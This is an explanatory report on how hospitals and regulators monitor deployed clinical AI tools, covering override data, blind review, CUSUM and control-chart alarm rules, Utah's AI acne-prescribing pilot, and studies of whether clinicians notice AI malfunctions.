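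The results come from a test dataset, and a radiologist with a queue of scans may respond to a red light less carefully than researchers hope. The monitor also tends to fail on very subtle bleeds and on features that resemble bleeding. Radiologists find these difficult too, so a green light is least dependable where they most need help. Fang and colleagues also found that performance differed by gender, age and race. Each new use requires its own labelled training data, which may be manageable for some hospitals because the monitor came close to its best performance with a quarter of the training data, or 4,592 subjects.

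A red light applies to one scan, but an overseer can also track the share of scans that get one over time. If that share triples after the hospital installs a new scanner, something probably needs investigating. A steady share is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because poor images could cause the same errors in all six models.

### What overrides and complaints mean

Users can override an output or complain about it. A complaint can arrive within minutes and may describe a problem that nobody thought to measure. Override rates take longer to build up but need little extra work to collect, because the software usually records overrides anyway. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) examines when a system's by-product data can support claims about its performance. Override records need the same scrutiny, because the same rate can mean opposite things.

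Overrides may fall because the system has improved, because users have stopped checking it, or because its output no longer reaches them in time. At a 2026 European radiology congress covered in DI Europe's *AI after deployment*, the consultant Sergey Morozov said that AI results sometimes arrive after radiologists have finalised their reports. Gaube and colleagues note that a radiologist is usually free to ignore an AI finding instead of accepting or rejecting it. Someone who ignores the tool altogether may never record an override.

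A high override rate is just as ambiguous. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Physicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, or 59.6 per cent. In nearly nine out of ten of those overrides, physicians said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, which are sensible responses to a correct alert. Workload affects the rate too. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, from the Mayo Clinic, describes a reminder to verify patients' home medications on admission. It fired by mistake when an outpatient clinician opened the record, and its override rate varied with the number of patients and how sick they were.

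Asking users why they overrode an alert helps only if they give a real reason. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Users selected no reason for 37.7 per cent of them, and for another 43.3 per cent they chose "physician approved override", which does not explain why. Few users typed their own reason, and 68 per cent of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

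*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) examines how often users override alerts and how often they are right to do so. An overseer needs both figures. Suppose radiologists used to override 12 per cent of the head CT tool's results and now override 6 per cent. If independent review finds that the tool's error rate has also halved, the tool has probably improved. If the error rate has not changed, the overseer should check whether overrides have fallen in the cases the tool got wrong, which would mean that radiologists are letting through errors they used to catch.

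A simpler weakness of complaints is that people stop making them. The statistics tutors lost interest when their comments seemed to have no effect, and a month without complaints from a busy ward may mean only that staff have given up reporting problems.

### Blind review of sampled cases

In a blind review, an expert judges a case without seeing the system's output, and someone else then compares the expert's judgment with that output. The review takes days or weeks and the expert's time is expensive, but it measures errors directly. The sample has to include cases that the system did not flag. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a simple audit of an AI tool for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in which staff check every chest X-ray that the tool marked as positive. The audit measures the share of positive results that are correct, but it does not measure how many collapsed lungs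 the tool missed.

The College's fuller audit uses software to search radiologists' reports for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and compare them with the tool's findings. An expert then examines the disagreements. The method counts a case as correct whenever the tool and the report agree, which is reasonable if the radiologist worked independently. If the radiologist saw the AI result before writing the report, agreement may reflect automation bias. The tool and the radiologist can also miss the same pneumothorax. A second radiologist who reads a random sample of scans without seeing the report or the AI result can find some of these shared mistakes.

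Independence is easiest to arrange before launch, in shadow mode, when the tool runs but clinicians cannot see its results. Staff can then also count the cases that the tool caught but radiologists missed, and divide that number by all confirmed cases to get what the College calls the enhanced detection rate. Repeating the audit after launch may reveal drift in the tool or in the people. If disagreement rises from 3 to 8 per cent, as in the College's example, reviewers need to find out whether the tool or the people changed.

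### When the output is free text

A reviewer can mark a flag on a scan right or wrong, but an AI scribe, which drafts a clinical note from a consultation, has no single correct output. Two good notes of the same visit may share few sentences, so agreement with a reference note is a poor test of quality. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), piloted its health system's monitoring measures on an AI scribe. According to UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring*, staff searched the literature for measures, then used a rapid consensus process to choose those that were feasible or addressed immediate priorities, such as safety, equity and effects on workflow.

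Experts who review notes also need a scoring guide, or each will apply their own standard. The example guide below concerns a patient who told her doctor she had stopped taking warfarin, a blood thinner.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accurate, though the style could be better | The note is wordy but records that she stopped |
| 1 | An error that would not affect her care | The note gives the wrong name for her pharmacy |
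| 2 | An error that could affect her care, but that a reader would probably catch | The note lists warfarin as both current and stopped |
| 3 | An error that could cause serious harm and is hard to spot | The note states clearly that she still takes warfarin |

Reviewers need the recording or transcript because they can't tell from a fluent note what it leaves out. Including a few previously scored notes, unmarked, in every batch also helps, because a change in their scores shows that the reviewers' standards have changed. Doctors' edits to a draft are the free-text equivalent of overrides and are just as ambiguous, since fewer edits may mean better drafts or less careful reading.

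A provider can also replace the language model behind a scribe without the hospital changing anything. Staff can check for this by running the same set of test cases at intervals. Guan and colleagues cite a study that gave GPT-4, an early language model from OpenAI, the same radiology examination questions several months apart. GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5 per cent of the time. Some of that variation may have been random, so staff should also run the test several times on the same day to measure how much the answers vary when the model has not changed.

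### Final outcomes

Patient outcomes are the most meaningful evidence but usually the slowest to arrive. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 mammograms from England's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up so the researchers could count cancers that appeared between screening rounds. An overseer who waited for such results would learn of a fault more than three years late. The researchers also ran the AI at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and 9,266 cases were enough for them to detect a distribution shift that required a new threshold.

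Tracking outcomes can reveal faults that other evidence misses. Guan and colleagues describe a study of how seven models for predicting acute kidney injury performed over nine years. The models still ranked patients well by risk, but their calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, got worse. A doctor could still have told which of two patients was in more danger, but could have been wrong about whether either needed treatment.

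Outcomes can be misleading because a useful system changes them. If a sepsis alert prompts early treatment and the patient recovers, the alert may later look like a false alarm. Recording practices also change. Finlayson and colleagues note that when the US Medicare and Medicaid agency introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while recorded mortality among sepsis patients fell. A model tested against those codes could have seemed to get worse even if the patients had not changed.

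Another obstacle is that tracking outcomes such as mortality takes a lot of time, integrated data and analytical skill, as the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) warns. Using an earlier outcome as a stand-in can save time. For example, Andersen and colleagues mention a proposal to judge a model of 30-day mortality by deaths within five days. This works only as long as the early deaths resemble the later ones.

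### What hospitals have put into use

Andersen and colleagues searched for monitoring methods up to November 2023 and found 39 relevant sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine reported a method that had been tested or implemented in clinical practice. Measures of accuracy were the most common, appearing in 27 sources, usually with little justification. Six sources covered monitoring outputs. Three covered fairness between patient groups, and only one of those reported a method used in practice. The review found one official guideline, whose writers seemed to assume that hospitals could easily obtain ground truth.

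Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review which found that only 9 per cent of AI health care tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They argue for testing separately whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen, since either can happen without the other. Keyes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe a broader framework that Stanford Health Care already uses, organised around system integrity, performance and impact. They designed it around the specific actions staff must take when a system does not behave as intended.

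## Telling a malfunction from ordinary errors

Blind review gives an overseer a count of errors, but the count varies from month to month even when the tool hasn't changed. If a month with four errors is followed by one with nine, the increase may be chance or the start of a malfunction. The overseer needs a rule for telling the two apart, and should choose it before seeing the counts.

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) takes such rules from the methods hospitals already use to control care quality. These methods separate common-cause variation, which comes from a system's ordinary errors, from special-cause variation, which comes from an unexpected change such as a new treatment guideline.

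Guan and colleagues write the test for degradation as an inequality:

m(now) < m(baseline) − δ

Here m is a measure of performance, such as accuracy, and δ is a margin that the hospital sets in advance. An overseer rarely knows m(now) and usually has only an estimate from a sample. If the sample is small, the estimate can cross the margin by chance.

### One hundred scans a month

Suppose a head CT tool reads 1,000 scans a month and is wrong on 5 per cent of them at baseline. Each month, experts blindly review 100 scans chosen at random. If errors occur independently, the number of errors X in the sample follows a binomial distribution:

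P(X = x) = C(100, x) × 0.05ˣ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ˣ

C(100, x) is the number of ways to choose x scans from 100. The experts will find five errors a month on average, but exactly five in only 18 per cent of months.

The hospital sets its alarm at 10 or more errors, a margin δ of four percentage points. When the system is working normally, the probability of 10 or more errors in a month is 2.8 per cent, so the alarm will sound falsely about once every three years. The chance of at least one false alarm in any one year is 29 per cent.

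If the error rate doubles to 10 per cent, the formula gives a 55 per cent chance of an alarm each month. The average wait for an alarm is 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8 months. The tool makes 50 extra errors a month, so it makes about 90 before the alarm. In about one case in eleven, no alarm sounds in the first three months, and the tool makes 150 extra errors in that time. Radiologists still read every scan and will correct many of these errors, so the number of patients harmed should be much smaller.

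The hospital can change the threshold, the sample size or both.

| Scans reviewed | Alarm at | False alarms, share of normal months | Chance of catching a rise to 10% each month | Average months to detect | Extra errors first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 or more | 3.8% | 38% | 2.6 | 130 |
| 100 | 8 or more | 12.8% | 79% | 1.3 | 63 |
| 100 | 10 or more | 2.8% | 55% | 1.8 | 91 |
| 100 | 12 or more | 0.4% | 30% | 3.4 | 168 |
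| 200 | 17 or more | 2.4% | 79% | 1.3 | 63 |

Lowering the threshold from 10 to 8 speeds up detection without adding reviewing time, but it will cause a false alarm about every eight months, and staff may stop taking alarms seriously. Doubling the sample gives the same speed with far fewer false alarms, but adds five hours of expert time a month if each scan takes three minutes.

These figures are based on a baseline of exactly 5 per cent, but the hospital has to estimate the baseline. If staff found 20 errors in 400 scans before launch, the true rate could plausibly be between 3 and 8 per cent. If it is 7 per cent, an alarm set at 10 errors will sound in 16 per cent of months even though the tool has not changed since launch. Checking more scans before launch would give a more precise estimate and make such false alarms less likely.

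### Control charts

A control chart plots a statistic over time, here the monthly error rate, with limits that mark its normal range. A point outside the limits sets off an alarm. The basic version is the Shewhart chart, which judges each point by itself. For a baseline rate p₀ and a sample of n, its upper limit is usually three standard deviations above the baseline:

p₀ + 3 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n) = 0.05 + 3 × √(0.05 × 0.95/100) = 0.115

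With 100 scans, that means an alarm at 12 errors. Two standard deviations would put the limit at 9.4 per cent, so the alarm would come at 10 errors, which is the hospital's threshold.

The chart's weakness is that its rule uses only one month's count at a time. Four months in a row with nine errors each would be worrying, yet none of those months crosses the limit.

### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far the errors exceed an allowance:

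Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), starting from S₀ = 0

Here xₜ is the number of errors in month t and k is the monthly allowance. The alarm sounds when S reaches a limit, h. A month with fewer than k errors reduces S, but never below zero, so a long run of such months cannot offset the errors from a later fault.

The allowance should lie between the normal count and the count that the hospital wants to catch. For a rise from p₀ to p₁, the standard choice is

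k = n × ln[(1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)] ÷ ln[p₁(1 − p₀)/(p₀(1 − p₁))]

which gives 7.2 errors for a rise from 5 to 10 per cent. With k rounded to 7 and h set at 6, six months might look like this:

| Month | Errors found | Errors minus 7 | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | +2 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | +1 | 4 |
| 6 | 9 | +2 | 6 (alarm) |

No month reached 10 errors, so an alarm set at 10 or 12 would not have gone off. But the experts found 34 errors in the last 400 scans, or 8.5 per cent.

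Two rules can be compared fairly only if they give false alarms at similar rates. The chart that raises an alarm at 12 errors and the CUSUM with k = 7 and h = 6 each give a false alarm about once every 19 years. The next table shows how many months each takes, on average, to raise an alarm when the CUSUM's running total starts at zero.

| True error rate | Control chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (false alarm) | 234 | 229 |
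| 7.5% | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 15% | 1.2 | 1.3 |

CUSUM detects small, lasting rises much sooner than the chart does, but the chart is slightly quicker after a large jump because one very bad month is enough to trigger it. A hospital can run both on the same counts, although together they produce more false alarms than either does alone. Feng and colleagues point out that to use CUSUM, staff must know the baseline and have decided what size of change to look for.

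In practice, some faults appear suddenly and others develop slowly. In *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, Faust, Wilson and colleagues describe two years of monitoring a model at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. The model predicts which inpatients need palliative care. Four data scientists took monthly turns checking it every Monday and Thursday, usually for five to ten minutes. They had no correct answers to compare its predictions with, so they watched its inputs and scores. One screen showed the last two weeks, which made sudden changes easy to see, and another showed each input's history since launch.

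Most of the problems the team logged were technical faults, such as a slow database or a server restart, and most of those ended the same day. In another case, the number of troponin tests, which detect heart damage, seemed to decline gradually because the laboratory had adopted a new code for the test that was not in the model's training data. The team linked the new code to the old input, and their log for July 2021 records that this repair made the scores drift. Anyone who didn't know about the repair could have mistaken the drift for a new fault.

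### Harder cases or a worse tool

An error count can also rise because the tool receives harder cases, even if it is no worse at any kind of case than it was at launch. Suppose the head CT tool is wrong on 15 per cent of scans from patients who have had brain surgery and 3 per cent of scans from everyone else. If the surgical patients supply one scan in six, the overall error rate is 5 per cent. If the hospital opens a neurosurgery unit and they come to supply half the scans, the rate rises to 9 per cent, and an alarm set at 10 errors will sound in about 41 per cent of months.

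The overseer can check for this by calculating how many errors the current mix of patients should produce. For 50 scans from each group, the expected number is 50 × 0.03 + 50 × 0.15 = 9. Nine observed errors would then be normal, while 16 would need another explanation. Feng and colleagues suggest handling seasonal variation the same way, by modelling the expected value and monitoring the difference from it. The hospital would still have to decide separately whether it can accept a 9 per cent error rate.

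### When the dangerous errors are rare

Missed bleeds are the errors that endanger patients, but most of the tool's 50 monthly errors may be false flags, which waste time. If 100 of the 1,000 scans show a bleed and the tool misses 5 per cent of those, it misses five bleeds a month. A monthly random sample of 100 scans would contain one of these misses every two months on average. An alarm set to sound at three or more misses in a sample would rarely be false, but if the miss rate doubled, the alarm would sound in only 8 per cent of months. Detecting the change would take about a year, during which the tool would miss some 60 extra bleeds.

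Reviewing the month's 100 confirmed bleeds instead solves much of the problem. The experts should then find about five misses at baseline and ten after the rate doubles. These numbers match the original example, so an alarm at 10 takes 1.8 months to sound, and the tool misses about nine extra bleeds in that time. But the list of confirmed bleeds usually comes from the radiologists' own reports, so the experts still need a random sample of unflagged scans to find bleeds that both the tool and the radiologists missed.

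Sometimes the experts find no errors at all. This proves less than it seems to. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. It puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3 per cent after zero errors in 100 cases, and at 0.6 per cent after zero in 500. For very small samples it sets the limit slightly too high, giving 30 per cent for ten cases when the exact figure is 26.

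The bound applies only if the cases are a fair sample and the reviewer would recognise every error. If the reviewer catches only 80 per cent of errors, the bound for 100 clean cases rises from 3 to nearly 4 per cent. The bound also applies only to the period in which the experts collected the sample, so 100 clean scans from March do not limit the possible error rate on scans from a scanner that arrived in April.

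### A failure in one subgroup

Suppose one of the hospital's scanners supplies 100 of the 1,000 monthly scans, the tool's error rate on its images jumps from 5 to 25 per cent, and nothing else changes. The overall rate rises only to 7 per cent, so the alarm at 10 errors has a 16 per cent chance of sounding each month. The alarm would take about six months to sound on average, and in that time the tool would make more than 120 extra errors, all on patients who used that scanner.

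The experts could have found the fault quickly with the same amount of work. If they had taken 50 of their 100 scans from that scanner and set an alarm at six errors, the chance of an alarm in the first month would have been 99 per cent. But they would have had to suspect that scanner beforehand, perhaps because it was new.

Watching every subgroup takes a lot of work and creates false alarms. If ten subgroups each had a sample of 100 and an alarm set at 10 errors, there would be at least one false alarm in 25 per cent of normal months. Raising each threshold to 12 would cut that to 4 per cent but slow down detection. The Mayo team faced a similar problem with 126 inputs. Its screen turned an input red when a statistical test at the 5 per cent level indicated drift. If such a test gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, about six inputs would turn red with nothing wrong. The team therefore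 also displayed how much each input mattered to the model, so that people could look at the important ones first.

For a head CT tool, a short list chosen in advance is probably best. It could reasonably include scanner, age group and previous surgery. Extra sampling would also be reasonable for a few months after any change that affects one of them.

### When the experts disagree

All of these calculations assume that the experts are right, but reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they overlook 20 per cent of the tool's errors and wrongly mark 3 per cent of its correct results as errors. A tool with a true error rate of 5 per cent will then appear to have one of

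0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0685

or nearly 7 per cent. An alarm at 10 would sound in about 15 per cent of normal months. If the true rate doubles, the apparent rate rises to 10.7 per cent, so a five-point change looks like one of less than four.

A constant reviewer bias is manageable if the same reviewers, following the same rules, also measured the baseline. A change of reviewer is harder to handle. If a lenient radiologist who wrongly marks 1 per cent of correct results as errors hands over to a strict one who marks 5 per cent, the apparent error rate immediately rises by nearly four points, which looks almost the same on a chart as a real malfunction.

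Raw agreement between reviewers can hide how serious this is. Imagine that two radiologists review the same 100 scans, that each marks seven errors, and that they agree on 94 scans. That seems reassuring, but they agree about only four of the ten scans that at least one of them marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

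Chance agreement is 0.07² + 0.93² = 0.87, so κ = (0.94 − 0.87)/(1 − 0.87), or about 0.54. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Having two experts read every scan would double the cost. It is cheaper to have both read the same 20 scans each month and a third expert settle any differences. If the error count rises while the two readers still agree as often as before, the tool is the more likely cause. If only one reader's count has risen, the overseer should check that reader first.

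### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah shows how these numbers apply when an AI system acts without a doctor's prior approval. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering adults an AI system that examines photographs of the face and prescribes topical acne treatments. State law ordinarily reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes the state's rules for 12 months and makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring. The state does not endorse the technology. The detailed safeguards are in a protocol that the company proposed, and any amendment needs written approval signed by all parties.

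Physicians review less as the pilot goes on, but accounts of the stages differ. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company's own description:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
- For up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
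- After that, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, a local news report, says the second stage covers about 500 more patients, which would bring the total to 600.

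The company says the system can move to the next stage only if it reaches 95 per cent agreement with physicians, has no serious adverse events, and receives the state's written approval. If the first target means at least 95 agreements in 100 cases, a system with a true agreement rate of 90 per cent would pass only 6 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 92 per cent would pass 18 per cent of the time. The company reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in real cases, but a system with a true rate of exactly 96 per cent would fail 21 per cent of the time. The target therefore helps screen out poor systems, but only roughly, and it is weaker if physicians see the AI's choice before forming their own view.

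Meeting the safety target is weaker evidence, because no serious adverse events in 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per cent, and none in 500 with a rate of up to 0.6 per cent. A treatment that seriously harmed one patient in 200 would have a 61 per cent chance of harming none of the first 100. Decades of experience with the drugs suggest that serious harm from a topical acne treatment is much rarer than that, and the first 100 patients add little to this evidence. The first stage can also end after four weeks, when the most recent patients may have used the treatment for only a few days.

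KSL quotes the company's medical adviser as saying that it had already tested more than 10,000 cases. That is enough cases to measure agreement with physicians precisely, if the cases resemble Utah's patients and the physicians judged them independently. The tests show little about side effects unless someone followed the patients afterwards.

The first stage may also include too few patients from some subgroups to reveal a high error rate. If one patient in ten has dark skin, on which redness is harder to see in a photograph, the stage will include about ten such patients. Ten correct prescriptions would still be compatible with an error rate of 26 per cent in that group. Utah's earlier pilot for AI prescription renewals did better with one kind of subgroup, the class of drug. Physicians had to check the first 250 renewals in each class before the system could renew that class by itself,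 according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If they found no errors in a class, the upper bound on its error rate would be 1.2 per cent. The acne pilot could set a similar minimum for each broad range of skin tone.

In the third stage, how well the monthly check works depends on how many patients sign up. With 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10 per cent sample gives 100 cases. If physicians normally disagree with 5 per cent of prescriptions, the check has a 55 per cent chance each month of catching a doubling of that rate, the same as for the head CT tool. With 200 prescriptions a month, the sample is only 20. An alarm set at four disagreements would seldom go off falsely, but it would take seven and a half months on average to catch a doubling. The first two stages last at least 12 weeks, which leaves at most about nine months of the pilot.

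A minimum number of reviews a month would be safer than a fixed percentage. The state could also apply a CUSUM to the figures it collects. Its director told KSL that the company submits monthly reports on patients served and outcomes observed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also expects companies to report publicly every quarter, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*, and to include the pilot's current phase and the dates of phase changes. Those dates matter for interpreting the counts, because fewer recorded disagreements after a phase change may only mean that physicians are reviewing fewer cases.

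## How well experts notice a malfunction

Most people who work with an AI system have no error counts or alarm rules. They see one output after another, often without learning which were right, and have to notice from the cases themselves that something has changed. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this by giving physicians and final-year medical students an AI system that failed while they were using it.

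### Forty heart sounds

The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, mainly by whether they heard a murmur. An AI system offered its own answer for every recording. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. But they had edited its answers by hand so that it was right on 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign of a malfunction.

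Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half had to record a classification first and could then revise it. The second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think a case through before they can rely on the AI.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. The first answers of the group that judged alone stayed about as accurate throughout, so the recordings had not become harder. The AI's bad advice was leading people away from correct judgments they could make without it. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants were right only when they overrode it. They did so on 58 per cent of recordings and ended up agreeing with it on the other 42 per cent.

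The group that judged before seeing the AI's answer scored 52 per cent in the last block, against 65 per cent for the group that saw the answer first. The gap is less than twice its standard error, so the lower score may be due to chance, but the results show no sign of the benefit the researchers had predicted.

Afterwards, six of the 48 participants (12.5 per cent) volunteered that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5 per cent) said so. That figure may overstate how many noticed, because no comparison group used an AI that stayed at 90 per cent, and some of the 18 might have said the same about a system that hadn't changed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

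The participants were experts only in a loose sense. Eighteen were final-year students, 19 were resident physicians still working under supervision, and only 11 were experienced physicians. Nearly half reported no professional experience, and one in six had used digital auscultation before. Accounting for experience did not change the results, but with only 11 experienced physicians the study could easily have missed a difference. Participants were also asked to diagnose with the AI as support, and they heard each patient's heart without seeing the patient. Cardiologists might do better if their hospital had asked them to watch for faults, or worse if they were tired and had a full clinic.

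### What ten cases could tell them

The participants didn't have the correct answers, so they could only compare the AI's answer with what they heard. Anyone with the correct answers would have spotted the fault in the second block, because a system that is right 96 per cent of the time makes four or more errors in only about one in 2,300 sets of ten cases.

Suppose a participant working alone is right on 80 per cent of recordings, close to the group's accuracy in the first block, and is no more likely to make a mistake on the recordings the AI gets wrong than on the others. The next table shows how often the participant and the AI would disagree.

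| Recordings | AI accuracy | AI's errors | Expected disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 2.6 |
| 11–20 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 missed abnormality | 4.4 |
| 21–30 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 missed abnormalities | 5.0 |
| 31–40 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 missed abnormalities | 8.0 |

If the AI had been as good as the researchers said, the participant would have disagreed with it about 2.2 times in ten. Four or more disagreements would have come up in 17 per cent of blocks and five or more in 5 per cent, so neither of the middle blocks was strong evidence of a malfunction by itself. Over the first 30 recordings, the participant would have disagreed about 12 times, compared with about seven for a healthy system. A healthy system would produce that many disagreements only 2 per cent of the time, but noticing this requires a tally, and few people keep one. Missing the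 malfunction in the last block is harder to excuse, since a healthy system would produce eight disagreements in ten less than once in 5,000 blocks.

A disagreement also doesn't reveal who is wrong. If the AI is right 96 per cent of the time and the participant 80 per cent, the share of disagreements in which the AI is at fault is

(0.04 × 0.80) ÷ (0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.20) = 0.14

or one in seven, and the sensible thing is usually to give way. If the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50 per cent, the same calculation gives 0.80, and giving way is usually a mistake. So a participant who has not realised that the system has failed will handle single cases badly for a perfectly good reason.

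The ratings fit this explanation. In the group that judged first, participants' confidence in their first answers had dropped by the third block, although those answers were no less accurate, while their trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led participants to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. They also think that hospitals and providers, which can follow figures across many patients, are better placed to detect a malfunction than a physician under time pressure.

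### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

A fault in a tool in use at a child-welfare service had a more encouraging outcome. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which used administrative records to predict whether a child would later be removed from home or reported again, and converted the risk into a score from 1 to 20. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the tool marked the call for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

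Some of the tool's live database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the score could leave out parts of a family's history that were in the county's own records. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared both sets of scores with workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch, excluding calls on which workers had no choice. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, so the fault was milder than the one in the heart-sound experiment.

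Workers overrode 34 per cent of all mandatory flags and 43 per cent of those that appeared only because of the fault. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. They investigated calls that should have carried the mandatory flag at roughly the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

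These extra investigations seem to have been justified. In the same 11-to-15 range, social workers offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with an underestimated score, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Workers did less well with scores that were too high. Outside the top bracket, they investigated those calls about as often as correctly scored ones, and even in the top bracket they accepted most of the false flags.

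The fault affected the score but not the workers' two other sources of information, the call itself and the county's data system, where the correct values were still available. Workers had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed.

Workers could have produced these figures without recognising that the tool was broken, if they formed a view from the call and the records and treated the score as one consideration among several. They did take some account of the tool, since after its launch they investigated 71 per cent of calls that deserved a mandatory flag, up from 58 per cent. De-Arteaga and colleagues remark that workers might have detected the glitch if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they did not detect it. They add that workers might instead have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped opening the records.

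Predictions about a child's future are often wrong even when the software works, so each bad score would have looked like an ordinary error. The workers oversaw individual cases well but apparently never noticed that the system was malfunctioning. The evidence that they oversaw cases well is retrospective, and it mainly compares their decisions with corrected scores, which don't establish what the correct decisions were.

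### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, helps explain why the two groups behaved so differently. It separates two reasons a person might miss an error. One is low sensitivity, which means the person has trouble telling a right output from a wrong one. The other is a high threshold, which means the person requires a lot of evidence before saying that something is wrong.

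The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) illustrates this with a memory test. One person recognises 84 per cent of the faces they saw earlier and mistakenly "recognises" 16 per cent of new ones. Another recognises 98 per cent of the old faces but also 50 per cent of the new ones. The second person gets fewer answers right overall, 74 per cent against 84, yet their memory is just as good. They merely say yes more readily. The usual measure of sensitivity is

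d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Both people have a d′ of about 2.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI, so a hit is a wrong output the overseer catches and a false alarm is a correct output the overseer challenges. Suppose a head CT tool gives 1,000 results, 50 of them wrong, and three radiologists, each with a d′ of 2, check them.

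| Radiologist's threshold | Wrong results caught, out of 50 | Correct results challenged, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 25 | 22 |
| Middling | 42 | 152 |
| Lenient | 49 | 475 |

With so few errors to find, a strict threshold for challenging the tool is defensible because it avoids hundreds of pointless challenges, though it lets half the errors through. If the tool begins to fail, the radiologist should become more suspicious, but must first notice the failure. Much of what researchers call automation bias may be reviewers keeping a threshold that suited a reliable system after the system has got worse. Poor sensitivity is a separate problem, because a reviewer who can't tell good outputs from bad ones will only challenge more of both if they become more suspicious.

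The Allegheny workers had two advantages over Schlicker's participants. The call and the records improved their sensitivity, and they were used to overriding the tool, since they overrode a third of its strongest recommendations. Schlicker's participants had only one noisy recording per patient, and their adviser had a published accuracy of 96 per cent.

The same distinction applies to judging whether the whole system has changed. A physician may notice that three answers were odd but be reluctant to report a fault, perhaps because complaining is awkward. To measure sensitivity to system-wide changes, researchers would need to know how often people report a decline when there has been none. The heart-sound experiment did not measure this.

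### Automation bias in other trials

Experience partly protects experts from being misled by a faulty AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82 per cent. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 20 and 46 per cent, so even the very experienced radiologists misread most of those mammograms.

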